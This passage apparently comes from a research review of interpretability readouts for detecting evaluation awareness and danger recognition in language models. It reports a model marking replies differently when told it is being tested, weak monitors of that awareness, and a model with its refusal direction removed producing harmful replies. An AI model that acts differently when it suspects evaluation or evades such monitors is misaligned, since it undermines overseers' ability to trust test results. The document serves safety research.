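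When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, the marker appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU exam questions and 14.8% of replies to WildChat prompts, which come from real chatbot users. Telling the model it was under evaluation raised the WildChat figure to 62.1%, and telling it the opposite lowered the figure to 0.2%.

The researchers could label every reply by whether it contained the marker, without asking the model anything. They recorded internal states before the marker appeared and scored each readout by its AUC at separating replies with the marker from those without it. They built every readout on the original Qwen model, which had never learned the marker, so no readout could succeed by detecting a plan to write §.

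The readouts tested were ten linear probes, 22 J-lens scores based on lists of words about evaluation and deployment, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a verbaliser made from a copy of the model, and here it was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives the best readout of each kind just before the reasoning begins, the point at which all three kinds did best overall.

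| Test set | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues of a test) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with cues of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores are unimpressive compared with a text-only floor. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973.

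As a baseline for the probes, the researchers put 12 neutral directions through the same layer selection. The neutral directions averaged 0.523, and their 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. With only 12 directions, the 95th percentile is close to the highest score, so it is a demanding threshold. Across all ten probes and 11 text positions, 8 of the 110 median scores exceeded that threshold.

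The oracle's baseline was the same model with its oracle training switched off. When each used its own best question, the oracle scored 0.632 and the baseline scored 0.580, so the training added only about 0.05. On the oracle's best question, the baseline scored 0.362, which made the gap look much larger, at 0.27.

The J-lens score has no equivalent baseline, and 0.717 is probably too high because the score was chosen as the best of 22 on these same test sets. A score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", modelled on the one Gurnee and colleagues used for Claude, reached only 0.531.

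Even if 0.717 is accurate, an empty readout would be only weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. If the scores with and without the marker follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unmarked replies would catch only about 20% of the marked ones. By the formula for positive controls, an empty readout would then multiply the odds that the model suspects nothing by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If those odds were even beforehand, the probability would rise from 50% to 54%.

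### How good is the marker as a label?

Some of the readouts' apparent errors may be errors in the marker. The researchers compared the marker with the original model's reasoning on 3,176 prompts. When the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item, the marker appeared 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. When it had suspected that the user was testing it, the marker appeared only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% on other prompts. So the marker tracks exam-like questions but largely misses suspicion about a user's motives, which safety researchers may care about more.

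On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, the marker appeared in 6.3% of cases even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

The marker also varies by chance. In eight rounds on the same 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, it appeared 11.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between rounds. The standard deviation would be zero if the prompt alone determined the marker, and about 2.3 points if every prompt had the same 11.9% chance. Eight rounds give only a rough estimate, but much of the marker's variation on this set may come from random sampling, which no readout taken before the reply can predict. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 if every prompt had the same chance, so the prompt mostly determines whether the marker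 appears there.

One probe direction came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". It predicted the marker no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. But adding it to the model's internal state raised the marker rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. So steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the direction works as a detector, just as the Minerva probe's accuracy didn't show that its direction controlled the answer.

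The low AUCs don't show that the information is missing from the model's states. A probe trained on the marker might find that information, but it could also succeed by detecting the plan to write §. Donnelly and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by building the readouts on the original model, so the readouts had to work on a model that further training had changed.

### Weaker signals of danger in weaker models

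In *Silent Alarm* (2026), Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues use the J-lens to compare how well models recognise dangerous requests. They also test quantised versions of each model, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They use 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark as dangerous prompts and 320 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary as safe ones.

SafetyAUC is the AUC for telling dangerous prompts from safe ones by a count of safety words. The count is the number of the lens's top 100 tokens, at the last token of each prompt, that are on a list of 170 safety words, added up over the layers. A separate model grades the replies for harm.

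| Model | SafetyAUC | Safety words per prompt, dangerous / safe | Harmful replies to dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 525 / 99 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 487 / 50 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 442 / 72 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 314 / 64 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 220 / 40 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 19 / 19 | 90.4% |

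Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that safety is broken in the last model's internal representation as well as in its replies. The word list makes this hard to establish because it mixes words for danger, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", with words for refusing, such as "cannot" and "apologize". The model's makers had removed the direction that leads to refusals, so refusal words would disappear from the lens even if the model still recognised danger. The paper cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

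A second list, of compliance words such as "sure" and "step", separates dangerous from safe prompts in this model with an AUC of 0.838. So the model's internal state does differ between the two sets. The difference could reflect recognition of danger, or the dangerous prompts may ask for instructions more often.

High scores have a similar problem. The model with extra safety training starts its replies to dangerous prompts by writing that the request is illegal, and "illegal" is on the list, so its SafetyAUC may partly reflect the words it is about to write. The harm grader may also overrate its replies, because they offer an alternative instead of a plain refusal.

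Qwen3-1.7B may score lower because it recognises fewer dangerous requests, or because it recognises them without moving towards any word on the list. Compressing its weights to 4 bits lowered its SafetyAUC by a further 0.041, even though the researchers refitted the lens for each version. The share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, so the model's behaviour gives no sign that compression made recognition worse.

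Prosvirnin and colleagues propose the score as a first screen for compressed models, so that a drop leads to more work or testing before release. A false alarm does little harm in that use. Treating an empty readout as reassurance that a model has no suspicion or doubt is riskier, because a miss then means a problem goes undetected.

Testing recognition directly would give the missing ceiling. The researcher quotes each of the 633 prompts and asks the model whether fulfilling the request would cause serious harm, allowing only YES or NO. The output margin between YES and NO gives an AUC on the same prompts as the lens. The researcher should try several wordings, since the wording affects the ceiling. A model whose refusals have been removed should still be able to answer, because the question doesn't require it to refuse anything.

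If Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.90 on this test, the lens's 0.895 matches what the model can do, and the weakness is probably in the model. If it scores 0.97, the model can recognise dangerous requests that the lens or the word list misses. The same comparison for the model with refusal removed would show whether 0.593 reflects lost recognition or only lost refusal words. The stored lens results for that model could also be recounted using only the danger words.

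Even if the model scores well on the direct question, it may not recognise the danger when nobody asks. A probe at the last token of the original request can test this. The probe needs a text-only floor, because the dangerous and safe sets come from different benchmarks and may differ in style as well as in danger.
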